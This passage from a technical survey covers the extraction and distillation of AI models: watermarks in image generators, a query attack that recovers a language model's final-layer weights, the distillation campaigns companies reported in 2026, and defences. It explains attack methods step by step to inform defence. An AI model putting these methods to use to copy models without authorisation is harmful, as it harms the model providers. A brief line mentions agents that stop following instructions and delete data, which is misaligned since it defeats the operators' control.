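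To test whether the watermark survives in the copy, researchers set the detector so that it wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked pictures, then measure what percentage of the copy's pictures it flags. If that is also 1 per cent, the watermark has vanished.

*Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (Meintz, Dubiński et al., 2025) tested Stable Signature, PRC and Tree-Ring, three established watermarks for latent diffusion models. The detectors found each watermark in 100 per cent of the target model's pictures but only 1 per cent of the copy's. The copy did not learn the mark even when the researchers trained it on a single marked picture 800 times.

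They identified two reasons why watermarks fail to pass into the copy. Some watermarks consist of fine pixel detail, which the encoder discards when it compresses the picture. The three in this test survive compression but disappear when the copy learns to remove noise from latents. Tree-Ring passed into a small diffusion model that works directly on pixels, and the detector found it in 80 per cent of that model's pictures. However, those pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so they would be of little use to most attackers.

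Later watermarks did better. The table gives the share of the copy's pictures in which the detector found the mark.

| Watermark | Target | Copy | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature, PRC, Tree-Ring | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1% |
| WIAR | VAR or RAR | Same model | 29–38% |
| BitMark | Infinity-2B | Same model | 99.7% |
| BitMark | Infinity-2B | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 96.9% |
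| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, LoRA | 52.3% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, all weights | 77.1% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SANA | 96.8% |

WIAR is Meintz and colleagues' own watermark for models that build a picture from a sequence of codes. At each step, a secret rule divides the possible codes into a green list and a red list, and the target slightly favours green. The detector counts the green codes in a suspect picture. If the lists are equally long, an unmarked picture of 680 codes has 340 green ones on average, with a standard deviation of 13. A picture with 400 green codes would be 4.6 standard deviations above average, beyond the threshold of 4 Meintz and colleagues used to declare a mark.

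A copy with the same design also learns to favour the green codes. But the mark did not transfer to a copy with a different design, even after intensive training on one picture, so an attacker could avoid it by starting from Stable Diffusion.

*BitMark* (2025) reports that a similar watermark can cross that gap. The method embeds the watermark in the bits from which another model, Infinity-2B, builds its pictures, and the detector still found it in 96.9 per cent of the pictures from a copy built on Stable Diffusion.

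For diffusion models, Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, mark the random noise from which each picture starts. They draw one noise pattern *A*, keep it secret, and mix it into the fresh noise η:

$$\eta' = \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta + \sqrt{\alpha}\,A$$

With α at 0.5, the starting noise for any two marked pictures has a correlation of 0.5, compared with zero for ordinary pictures. A small network then learns to recognise pictures generated from this pattern.

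Tree-Ring also marks the starting noise, but its mark did not survive in a latent diffusion copy. The two teams used different copies and training sets, so their results are not directly comparable. A plausible reason for the difference is that SERUM's pattern affects the whole picture strongly enough to give all marked pictures a shared feature, which a copy learns from its training pictures. The pattern also slightly reduced picture quality, raising the average FID of the marked pictures from 17.90 to 18.96.

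Even SERUM's lowest detection rate, 52.3 per cent, would be strong evidence of copying, because the provider can test many pictures. Among 100 pictures from an unrelated model, the detector should flag about one, and the probability that it flags ten or more is less than one in a million. It would flag about 52 of 100 pictures from a copy with SERUM's mark. This calculation assumes that the false-positive rate is 1 per cent for every unrelated model. If the detector flags one unrelated model's pictures more often than that, testing more of them will not correct the error.

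An attacker can also try to remove the mark before training. Kociszewski and colleagues found that detection of SERUM's mark stayed between 88 and nearly 100 per cent after six kinds of attack, but fell to 58 per cent after the most destructive one, which passes the picture through a video generator. They tested removal and training separately, so it is unclear how often the mark would survive removal followed by training.

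Watermarks could also show which customer collected the pictures. Kociszewski and colleagues assigned each customer a different pair of patterns from a set of 135, enough for 9,045 customers, and identified the right customer for 99.8 per cent of unaltered pictures. They tested this on the service's own pictures, not on those of a copy. *HMARK* (2025) describes a watermark carrying an identifying message that is designed to remain readable in the pictures of a model trained on marked ones.

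## Copying language models through their public interfaces

Language models have something in common with both classifiers and image generators. They write one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and choosing the next token is a classification problem. The input is the text so far, and the labels are all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, roughly 100,000 of them for GPT-4. The model gives each token a probability, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The finished answer is therefore a sample, like a picture from a GAN. For a prompt *x* and an answer of *T* tokens, the two descriptions fit together like this:

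$$p_g(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_g(y_t\mid x, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})$$

Each factor on the right is a classifier's output, and the product on the left is a generator's distribution.

An attacker's options depend on whether the interface returns token probabilities or only text. Suppose the target model begins its answer to a question with "Yes" 30 per cent of the time. If the interface returns token probabilities, the attacker can read this probability from one query. If it returns only text, the attacker has to ask the same question about 2,100 times to estimate the probability with a standard error of 0.01.

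### Measuring a model's width

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used token probabilities to recover exact weights from commercial language models, which nobody had done before. Their attack works on the last layer. By that point the network has turned the text into a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state *g(x)*, and *h* is the model's width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. The result is a raw score for each token, called a logit, and a final formula turns logits into probabilities:

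$$z = W\,g(x), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The width is usually a few thousand, far smaller than the vocabulary, so the logits cannot vary freely. Take a toy model with three tokens and a width of 2, where the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A hidden state (*a*, *b*) then gives the logits (*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*). Three prompts might produce these:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Logits |
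|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3) |
| Second | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 2) |
| Third | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4) |

The third set of logits is half the first plus 1.25 times the second. Every further prompt will also give a combination of the first two, so the attacker learns that the width is 2. In a model with a width of 2,048, every set of logits after the first 2,048 is a combination of earlier ones.

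Real logits contain rounding errors, which make every set look slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore put the sets of logits side by side in a matrix *Q* and computed its singular values, which measure how far the data spreads in each independent direction. The values drop sharply where only rounding errors remain, so the number of values before the drop estimates the model's width. This estimate was within one of the true width on five of six open models. On the smallest GPT-2, the attack found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

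### Recovering the final layer

The same matrix also gives away *W*, apart from one ambiguity. In the toy model, the attacker can write the first two sets of logits as columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&0\\3&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}=W\,G$$

The left side is the secret matrix multiplied by an unknown 2 by 2 matrix *G*. With real data, the singular value decomposition $Q = U\Sigma V^{\top}$ recovers this product more accurately, with $U\Sigma = WG$ for some *G*. An attacker cannot determine *G* from the logits, because a model with the final layer *WG* and the hidden state $G^{-1}g(x)$ produces exactly the same logits. The scale of a ReLU neuron's weights is ambiguous in the same way.

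Companies didn't return full lists of logits, so Carlini and colleagues had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's interface returned the logarithms of the five highest probabilities and let customers add a bias *B* to the logits of chosen tokens, a feature meant for steering the output. A large bias pushes four otherwise invisible tokens into the top five, next to the token *R* that was already the most likely. The sum in the formula for $p_i$ is the same for all five, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts:

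$$z_R - z_i = \ln p_R - \ln p_i + B$$

With a bias of 10 and returned values of −7.1 for *R* and −0.1 for token *i*, the difference between their logits is −7 + 10 = 3. The paper has a minus sign before the bias, which would give −17. This must be an error because *R* has the highest logit, so the difference has to be positive.

With OpenAI's permission, they ran the attack on five of its models:

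| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths. For ada and babbage, the recovered weights differed from the real ones by no more than about 0.0007 once the researchers allowed for *G*.

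The attack copies the final layer very accurately, but that layer is a very small part of the model. In the open model LLaMA 7B, which has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the final layer holds 131 million weights, about 2 per cent of the total. In LLaMA 65B the share is 0.4 per cent. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach the next layer down. The cryptanalytic attacks on ReLU networks don't help, because a language model accepts only whole tokens and its layers differ from those in ReLU networks. An outsider who knows the width can make a better guess at the model's overall size, but can't run the model with only its final layer.

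Google and OpenAI both changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. Forbidding customers to combine the logit bias with returned probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive. An attacker who sees only the most likely token can still adjust the biases until another token replaces it, much like searching for a classifier's decision boundary. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when probabilities were available. Removing the bias altogether stops these attacks but inconveniences customers who use it to constrain the output. A provider could also add random dimensions to the final layer so that the attacker measures the wrong width.

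### Training on text alone

When the interface returns only text, the attacker trains an existing language model to predict the target's answers token by token. The copy minimises

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_c(y_t\mid x,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})$$

which is the ordinary loss for training a language model, with the target's answers in place of human text. This is distillation. An answer of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 predictions to learn from, so a single exchange carries much more than a classifier's label does.

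Early results suggested that the copies were mostly superficial. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reported that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style and followed instructions better, but hardly improved in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Paid raters had trouble noticing these weaknesses because a confident, well-organised answer looks good even when it is wrong. The paper concluded that a company with a strong underlying model had a lead, but that companies with equally strong models could easily copy each other's behaviour.

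Both parts of that conclusion matter more now because the copying models are much stronger and the target models now reason at length before they answer. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a problem, shows how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself. Large providers usually hide the trace and return a short summary with the final answer.

Studies disagree on whether hiding a model's reasoning traces protects it from being copied. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, describes training the same small model on either the company's exact traces or the summaries. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that the students trained on exact traces did better on coding and defensive security tasks after fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses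 Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that data anyone can easily get from current interfaces improved a copy's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces would.

The amount of reinforcement learning may explain the disagreement. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems many times and gets rewards for correct answers, so it can only learn from a problem that it sometimes solves. A copy that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 tries. If rough imitation raises its rate to one in 20, the chance is 56 per cent, and reinforcement learning can then raise the rate further. Exact traces may therefore improve a copy's performance at the start of this training but not at the end. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, on different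 tasks, and it has a commercial reason to keep its traces private, so its result doesn't rule this out.

### The campaigns that companies and governments reported

Accusations of large-scale copying became public in quick succession in 2026. On February 12, OpenAI told US lawmakers in a memo that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its models, as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, Anthropic gave figures for each of the three laboratories it accused:

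| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts asked for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools |

The total averages nearly 700 exchanges for each of the 24,000 accounts, which a busy programmer could easily match. MiniMax made about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek less than 1 per cent. But some of DeepSeek's requests were unusual because they asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A laboratory can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that the copy learns from Claude's judgement without imitating its text.

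Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence" based on network addresses, request metadata, signs in the infrastructure behind the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It used the metadata to trace DeepSeek's campaign to particular researchers there and to match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within a day.

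CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a White House memorandum of April 23 that blamed foreign entities, mainly in China, for deliberate, industrial-scale activity. The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says that they extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the "critical core" of their development work. It also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, its most capable model, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

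Parts of the advisory are careless. It says DeepSeek collected data for its V3 and R1 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 that year, which might explain some of the list but not the dates. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download.

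OpenAI's report of September 30 describes a smaller operation aimed specifically at hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives the company's figures. OpenAI saw the first activity on July 1. At the peak, on July 24 and 25, it counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, or four per user, compared with hundreds per account in Anthropic's case. By July 28 there were 15,000 suspicious users, and OpenAI shut the operation down. According to OpenAI, the operators did not directly access its databases or stored conversations, and it has since fixed the flaw they used. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and says it can't tell whether the rest is connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson that it was withholding further details for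 security reasons.

### How the accused replied

Most of the responses to the September advisory came from the Chinese government. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry called the claims groundless in a statement carried by Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

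That last point doesn't quite answer the accusation. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for others to build on, whereas Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Its complaint is about fraudulent accounts and breached terms. The ministry has a stronger case about the technique itself, which the advisory also calls legitimate and useful.

In July, US officials accused Moonshot of stealing abilities for its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that some independent researchers saw no proof of distillation, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. The later advisory named the models Moonshot allegedly used, but it did not include the underlying records either.

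### What traffic can and cannot prove

A provider's logs are good evidence of what somebody collected, because they record how many exchanges took place, which abilities the prompts targeted and how the traffic changed when a new model appeared. If the attributions are right, at least three laboratories wanted Claude's outputs in bulk and put some effort into getting them. The MiniMax case is the most informative, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training and matched the campaign's timing to MiniMax's public plans.

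The logs end when the answers leave the provider, so they don't show which answers went into training or how the rival model would have turned out without them. To find out, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the collected data, and compare the results. The academic teams that trained image editors on GPT-4o's pictures could make such comparisons because they controlled the training, but here only the accused companies could do so.

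Anthropic nevertheless writes that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models. It has an interest in a large estimate, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the laboratories' work. But the scale of a campaign is a poor guide to its effect. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions that a large model trains on, yet a small amount of well-chosen data late in training can change a model a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a copy's abilities depend partly on the number of outputs collected and partly on the computing power available for training.

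If a suspect model writes like Claude or calls itself Claude, that does not prove its developer copied Claude through its public interface. The open web is full of text by commercial models, and a laboratory that trains on web pages will pick up some of it without sending any queries.

### Detecting distillation traffic

Detecting extraction requires comparing accounts, because one account's prompts may look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a request for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, which any customer might send. Tens of thousands of variations of that request, sent from hundreds of accounts with coordinated timing, are much less likely to be innocent. The company looks for heavy volume in a few narrow areas, repetitive structure, and shared payment methods or infrastructure. A monitor like PRADA, which examines one customer's queries at a time, would miss most of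 these signs.

The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest further signs, including new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their price. They also want providers to compare records, because a campaign spread over several companies may look small to each.

OpenAI now bans whole networks of linked accounts. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the November post, puts the number at thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a week. A count of bans measures effort more than success, since it leaves out undetected campaigns and includes any honest customers banned by mistake. There could be many of them. If 1,000 accounts in a million belong to distillers, a detector that catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag 990 distillers and 9,990 honest customers.

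### Making the answers less useful

The other approach is to answer the attacker's queries but make the answers less useful for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. With the detector in the example above, a provider would send altered answers to ten honest customers for every distiller it caught, so it would need either a much better detector or changes too small for customers to mind.

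Some defences change the output for every user so that an attacker's model learns less from it. *The Distillation Game* proposes one called Product-of-Experts, which combines the target with a small stand-in for the attacker's model at every token. In the simplest form of such a combination, the provider multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them. If the target gives two possible tokens 0.6 and 0.4, and the stand-in gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, or 0.27 and 0.73 after rescaling. The attacker's model learns less from this output because it is closer to what that model would have written anyway. The drawback is that the target's first choice is now the less likely token.

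Such defences are probably less effective than they appear in tests. Most tests assume an attacker who trains on every answer equally and then stops. *The Distillation Game* let the attacker give more weight to the most valuable answers, and the copies recovered substantially more ability on two sets of mathematics problems than in the usual test. Javaheri and colleagues let the attacker continue with reinforcement learning, and some defences that had seemed to work failed. They expect little from any defence that leaves enough information to reconstruct the reasoning approximately, and suggest studying defences that treat a whole batch of answers together.

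OpenAI's main result comes from an internal test in which attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra, as O'Shei reports. This is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI tried, but the test measures whether exact traces get out, and a distiller may not need them if Javaheri and colleagues are right.

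Hiding the reasoning also hurts honest customers. O'Shei points out that they pay for the reasoning tokens, and that the trace often shows the first sign that an automated agent has stopped following its instructions. A customer who sees only a summary may notice the problem later, perhaps after the agent has deleted something.

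## Why a query reveals different things about a classifier and a generator

Hu and Pang give two reasons why stealing a generator differs from stealing a classifier. A generator returns only images, so the attacker gets no labels or probabilities, and there is no test set for scoring the copy. Mi and colleagues add another reason for image translation models. When a classifier gives two similar inputs different labels, the attacker knows that a decision boundary runs between them and can query there next. The picture an image translation model returns doesn't help the attacker choose queries in this way.

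These differences depend less on the kind of model than on two features of the interface: whether the attacker chooses the input, and whether the output also depends on randomness the attacker can't see. This is easy to see in models with few parameters, because simple arithmetic gives the number of queries needed to copy them.

### A threshold and a mean

A simple classifier might label every number between 0 and 1, with "no" below a secret threshold and "yes" above it. An attacker can find the threshold by binary search, which halves the interval containing it with each query. After ten queries, that interval is 1/1,024 wide, so the attacker knows the threshold to within 0.001.

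If a generator returns random numbers with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, the average of *n* outputs estimates the mean with a standard error of 1/√*n*, so an error of 0.001 takes a million outputs. The attacker can't speed this up by choosing better queries, because a request has no input and each output is another draw from the same distribution.

The generator's attacker can't choose inputs and also has to deal with noise. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) helps to separate these two problems. It treats extraction as active learning, in which a learner picks its own examples. The number of examples needed to learn a threshold to within an error of ε grows with log(1/ε) if the learner picks them and with 1/ε if they arrive at random. The attacker needs about 2,000 random points before the gap around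 the threshold averages 0.001.

| What the attacker estimates | Queries for a precision of 0.001 | Queries for one more decimal place |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, from chosen inputs | 10 | 3 or 4 more |
| Threshold, from random inputs | About 2,000 | 10 times as many |
| Mean, from random outputs | 1,000,000 | 100 times as many |

A useful copy rarely needs three decimal places. With 50,000 outputs, the standard error of the mean is 0.0045 standard deviations. This may partly explain why Hu and Pang's copies were already good at 50,000 images. Increasing the number to 90,000 reduces this kind of error by only a quarter.

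### How much a classifier thief gains by choosing queries

Binary search for a threshold is the best case for Mi and colleagues' argument. The advantage carries over to linear classifiers with many features, at least under some assumptions about the data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted most of the linear classifiers they tested with nine cents' worth of queries at Amazon's prices. When the service randomly gave wrong labels at a fixed rate, the cost rose about 40-fold, but only to $3.65.

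The advantage disappears when the queries all return the same label. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) describes a network whose output is zero except in a narrow bump. Similarly, if a classifier returns "yes" only between 0.437 and 0.438, queries at 0, 0.5 and 1 all return "no", and the attacker has no reason to search one half before the other. Finding the "yes" interval takes up to about 1,000 evenly spaced queries.

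Choosing queries also helps much less with the networks that attackers want to copy. When Oliynyk and colleagues chose generated pictures by how uncertain the copy was about them, agreement between the copy and the original rose by about 5 percentage points at best and sometimes fell. The contrast that Mi and colleagues draw is therefore much weaker for a photograph classifier than for a single threshold.

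### A generator made of one matrix

A generator can be as easy to copy as a logistic regression if the attacker sees its latent codes. The simplest example is linear:

$$x = Az + b$$

Suppose the code *z* has two numbers and the "image" *x* has two pixels, with

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}10\\5\end{pmatrix}$$

The code (0, 0) returns (10, 5), which is *b*. The code (1, 0) returns (12, 6), and subtracting *b* leaves (2, 1), the first column of *A*. The code (0, 1) returns (10, 6), which gives the second column, (0, 1). With *k* numbers in the code, *k* + 1 queries recover the whole generator, much as *d* + 1 queries recover a logistic regression.

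The attacker doesn't need to choose the codes. Any *k* + 1 random codes will almost certainly be enough, provided the attacker sees them, because each output is exact. The generator also returns more information per query than a classifier. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, whereas one label out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits.

This example also weakens Mi and colleagues' point that a picture doesn't show which query was informative. After querying (0, 0) and (1, 0), the attacker can predict that the code (2, 0) will return (14, 7), so sending it would add nothing. The attacker can't yet predict the output for (0, 1), so that query is useful. With a real image translation model, an attacker could train two copies and send the inputs on which their pictures differ most. Mi and colleagues did not try this, and with badly matched data the method might select more statues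 of horses.

### What remains unknown when the code is hidden

If the owner publishes images without their codes, the attacker can't solve for *A*. When the codes come from a standard Gaussian, the outputs follow a Gaussian with mean *b* and covariance $AA^\top$, and these two quantities are all that the outputs can reveal. Many different matrices give the same covariance. For any rotation *R*,

$$(AR)(AR)^\top = ARR^\top A^\top = AA^\top$$

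Rotating the codes in the example by 90 degrees gives

$$AR=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad (AR)(AR)^\top=AA^\top=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

A copy with this matrix turns the code (1, 0) into (10, 6), while the target turns it into (12, 6). Yet both models produce any given image with the same probability. As *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) explains, no data-based procedure can distinguish two models that give the observed data the same distribution.

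This matters to someone who needs the target's own codes. For example, a customer who has stored faces as codes for the target could not recover those faces with the copy. A thief who only wants new images loses nothing, since the copy's fidelity distance is zero.

The rotation is ambiguous because a standard Gaussian looks the same from every direction. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, contrast this with linear models whose codes have independent, non-Gaussian coordinates, where only the order and scale of the coordinates remain uncertain. If both numbers in the example's code were uniform between −1 and 1, the codes would fill a square and the outputs would fill a parallelogram with edges parallel to the columns of *A*. An attacker with enough outputs could work out the columns from the parallelogram's shape, except for their order and signs. The three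 GANs that Hu and Pang attacked all use Gaussian codes. Xi and Bloem-Reddy also note that nonlinear generators have many more ambiguities than linear ones.

### One kind of network, easy or hard to learn

Hiding the inputs can also make the distribution itself hard to learn. Two results from learning theory both concern networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

Chen, Klivans and Meka prove that an algorithm can learn any such network in polynomial time if the attacker chooses the inputs and sees the exact outputs. The algorithm finds a representative of each group of similar neurons and combines these representatives into a network with a small average error on Gaussian inputs. It doesn't recover every weight, which is impossible in general because neurons can nearly cancel each other out. An attacker who can set a generator's latent codes could apply the algorithm to one pixel at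 a time.

Chen, Li and Li (2022), in *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard*, prove that when the attacker sees only the outputs for random Gaussian inputs, no polynomial-time "statistical query" algorithm can learn the output distribution of every such network. These algorithms, which include almost all popular learning methods, use only averages over the samples, known to within a small error. The result holds even if each output depends on very few neurons and the attacker wants only to approximate the target's distribution, not recover its weights.

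The proof constructs generators whose outputs cannot be distinguished from Gaussian noise by any test based on simple averages. The outputs' means and covariances almost match those of the noise, although the distributions are far apart. A Fréchet distance computed directly on the outputs would therefore be close to zero for a "copy" that produced only noise. FID uses Inception features, so it might detect the difference.

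Hu and Pang's results are consistent with this proof. The proof concerns specially constructed networks and requires a close match to the whole distribution, while Hu and Pang copied ordinary image generators and measured success with FID. Real generators may be much easier to copy than the worst case, or the copies may differ from their targets in ways that FID can't detect.

### Choosing prompts for a language model

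Hu and Pang's point about missing scores doesn't apply to every generator, because a language model's interface can return token probabilities. Even when the interface returns only text, the attacker chooses the prompt, which determines the distribution the model samples its answer from.

*Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) uses an example called parity with noise. Suppose a model outputs 100 random bits and then a check bit. The check bit shows whether a secret subset of those positions contains an odd number of ones, but it is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method can find the subset from random samples.

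An attacker who chooses the first 100 bits can find the subset easily. If only the seventh bit is 1, the check bit will usually be 1 when position seven belongs to the subset and 0 when it doesn't. The attacker sends this prompt 21 times and takes the majority answer, which is wrong about once in a million. Doing the same for every position takes 2,100 queries.

Hidden Markov models can contain this problem. These simple language models move between unseen states and output a symbol at each step. Kakade and colleagues proved that an attacker can learn any of them efficiently if the interface returns exact probabilities. Their proof for sampled text alone needed an extra condition on the model.

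*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) removed that condition. A model has rank *S* if the probabilities of all continuations of any prompt are a weighted sum of those for *S* fixed prompts. The attacker finds a small set of such prompts for each length and learns how the weights change when the text grows by one token. Small errors in these weights could multiply at every token, so the copy corrects its probabilities at each step. The number of queries is polynomial in the rank, vocabulary size and text length.

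Large language models are not known to have low rank in this sense, but their logits are closer to low-rank. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for learning models whose logits are approximately low-rank, using queries that return the probability of every possible next token. Random samples would not be enough, because even a model with a logit rank of 2 can contain the parity problem.

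In a test on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, a simplified version of the algorithm produced a copy that wrote readable but muddled sentences. The proof doesn't yet cover larger models, because it needs the error of a rank-*d* approximation to fall much faster than it did in measurements on the open model OLMo2-1b. There, the error fell roughly as $d^{-0.1}$, so halving it would take about 1,000 times the rank. Commercial services also don't return probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so this is evidence of what chosen prompts make possible in principle, not a practical attack.

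### Limiting queries and sharing randomness

Hu and Pang consider query limits the only good defence against a close copy of a GAN. The small models suggest that these limits protect generators better than simple classifiers. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries would still be uncertain of the generator's mean by about 0.03, but would need only ten queries to locate the classifier's threshold.

Theory offers little help in setting a limit on how many images a generator's owner can safely release, so the owner has to find it by experiment. For classifiers, one number, the VC dimension, largely determines how many random examples a learner needs. It is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) describes a proof that no comparable scale-independent number can determine how many examples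 are needed to learn a distribution.

Attackers can also get round a limit by opening more accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that uses the generator's randomness. It writes each output as *G(q, ε)*, where *q* is the prompt and ε is noise that the provider draws. In the simplest version, without prompts, the provider computes the noise from a secret key and the number of requests the account has made. Successive requests from one account get independent noise, so a customer with a single account notices nothing. But the seventh request, for example, gets the same noise on every account.

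An attacker with 50 accounts and 1,000 requests on each therefore collects only 1,000 different images, 50 times each. In the example of the mean, the standard error rises by a factor of about seven, from 0.0045 to 0.032. When the generator takes prompts, the noise depends on the prompt's meaning and on how many similar prompts the account has already sent. Sharing noise in this way made the copied models worse in tests on image generation, mathematics and coding.

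The defence should work best against attackers who want one narrow skill, because their similar prompts would get more repeats than varied ones. The defence also requires the provider to control the noise, so it can't protect a GAN whose customers supply the latent codes, or a classifier that always returns the same label for the same input.

### Scoring a copy without the owner's test set

Hu and Pang's point about test sets concerns how researchers score a copy. Attackers seldom have the owner's test set, whether they steal a classifier or a generator. For example, the classifier copies that Oliynyk and colleagues trained on generated pictures scored much better on the attacker's own test pictures than on real photographs.

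An attacker who steals a GAN can measure the fidelity distance more easily than one who steals a classifier, because it requires only new images from the target. Image translation falls in between, because the attacker can compare the copy and the target on the same input but may not have inputs like the owner's.

No single score can show how well a copy matches a text-to-image service. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to copy the service's ability to follow prompts, its visual style, its distribution of images and its special skills. A copy can reproduce one of these well and another badly.

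### The cases side by side

The table describes each kind of model with the interface its owners usually offer. The entries can differ for the same model if the interface is different. For example, a GAN's owner who publishes a batch of images reveals only their distribution, while an owner who lets users submit latent codes also reveals which code produces which image.

| Target | What the attacker chooses | What comes back | What the copy must match | How researchers score success | What leaks | Which defence remains |
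|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The input | A label, perhaps probabilities | The label for each input | Accuracy and agreement on test inputs | The decision boundary; for small networks, the weights | Hiding probabilities, query limits, monitoring |
| GAN | Latent codes, or nothing | An image | The distribution of images | FID to the target and to the training data | The training distribution, less its rare types; some membership | Query limits, deleting the discriminator, tests for stolen copies |
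| VAE or diffusion model, attacked for its data | Codes or captions, or nothing | An image | Nothing, unless the attacker also trains a copy | Success at identifying or reproducing training records | Membership; near-copies of some training images | More training data, differential privacy |
| Image translation model | The input picture | A changed picture | The output for each input | FID, PSNR, human ratings | The style or filter the model applies | Query limits, though one picture is enough for some models |
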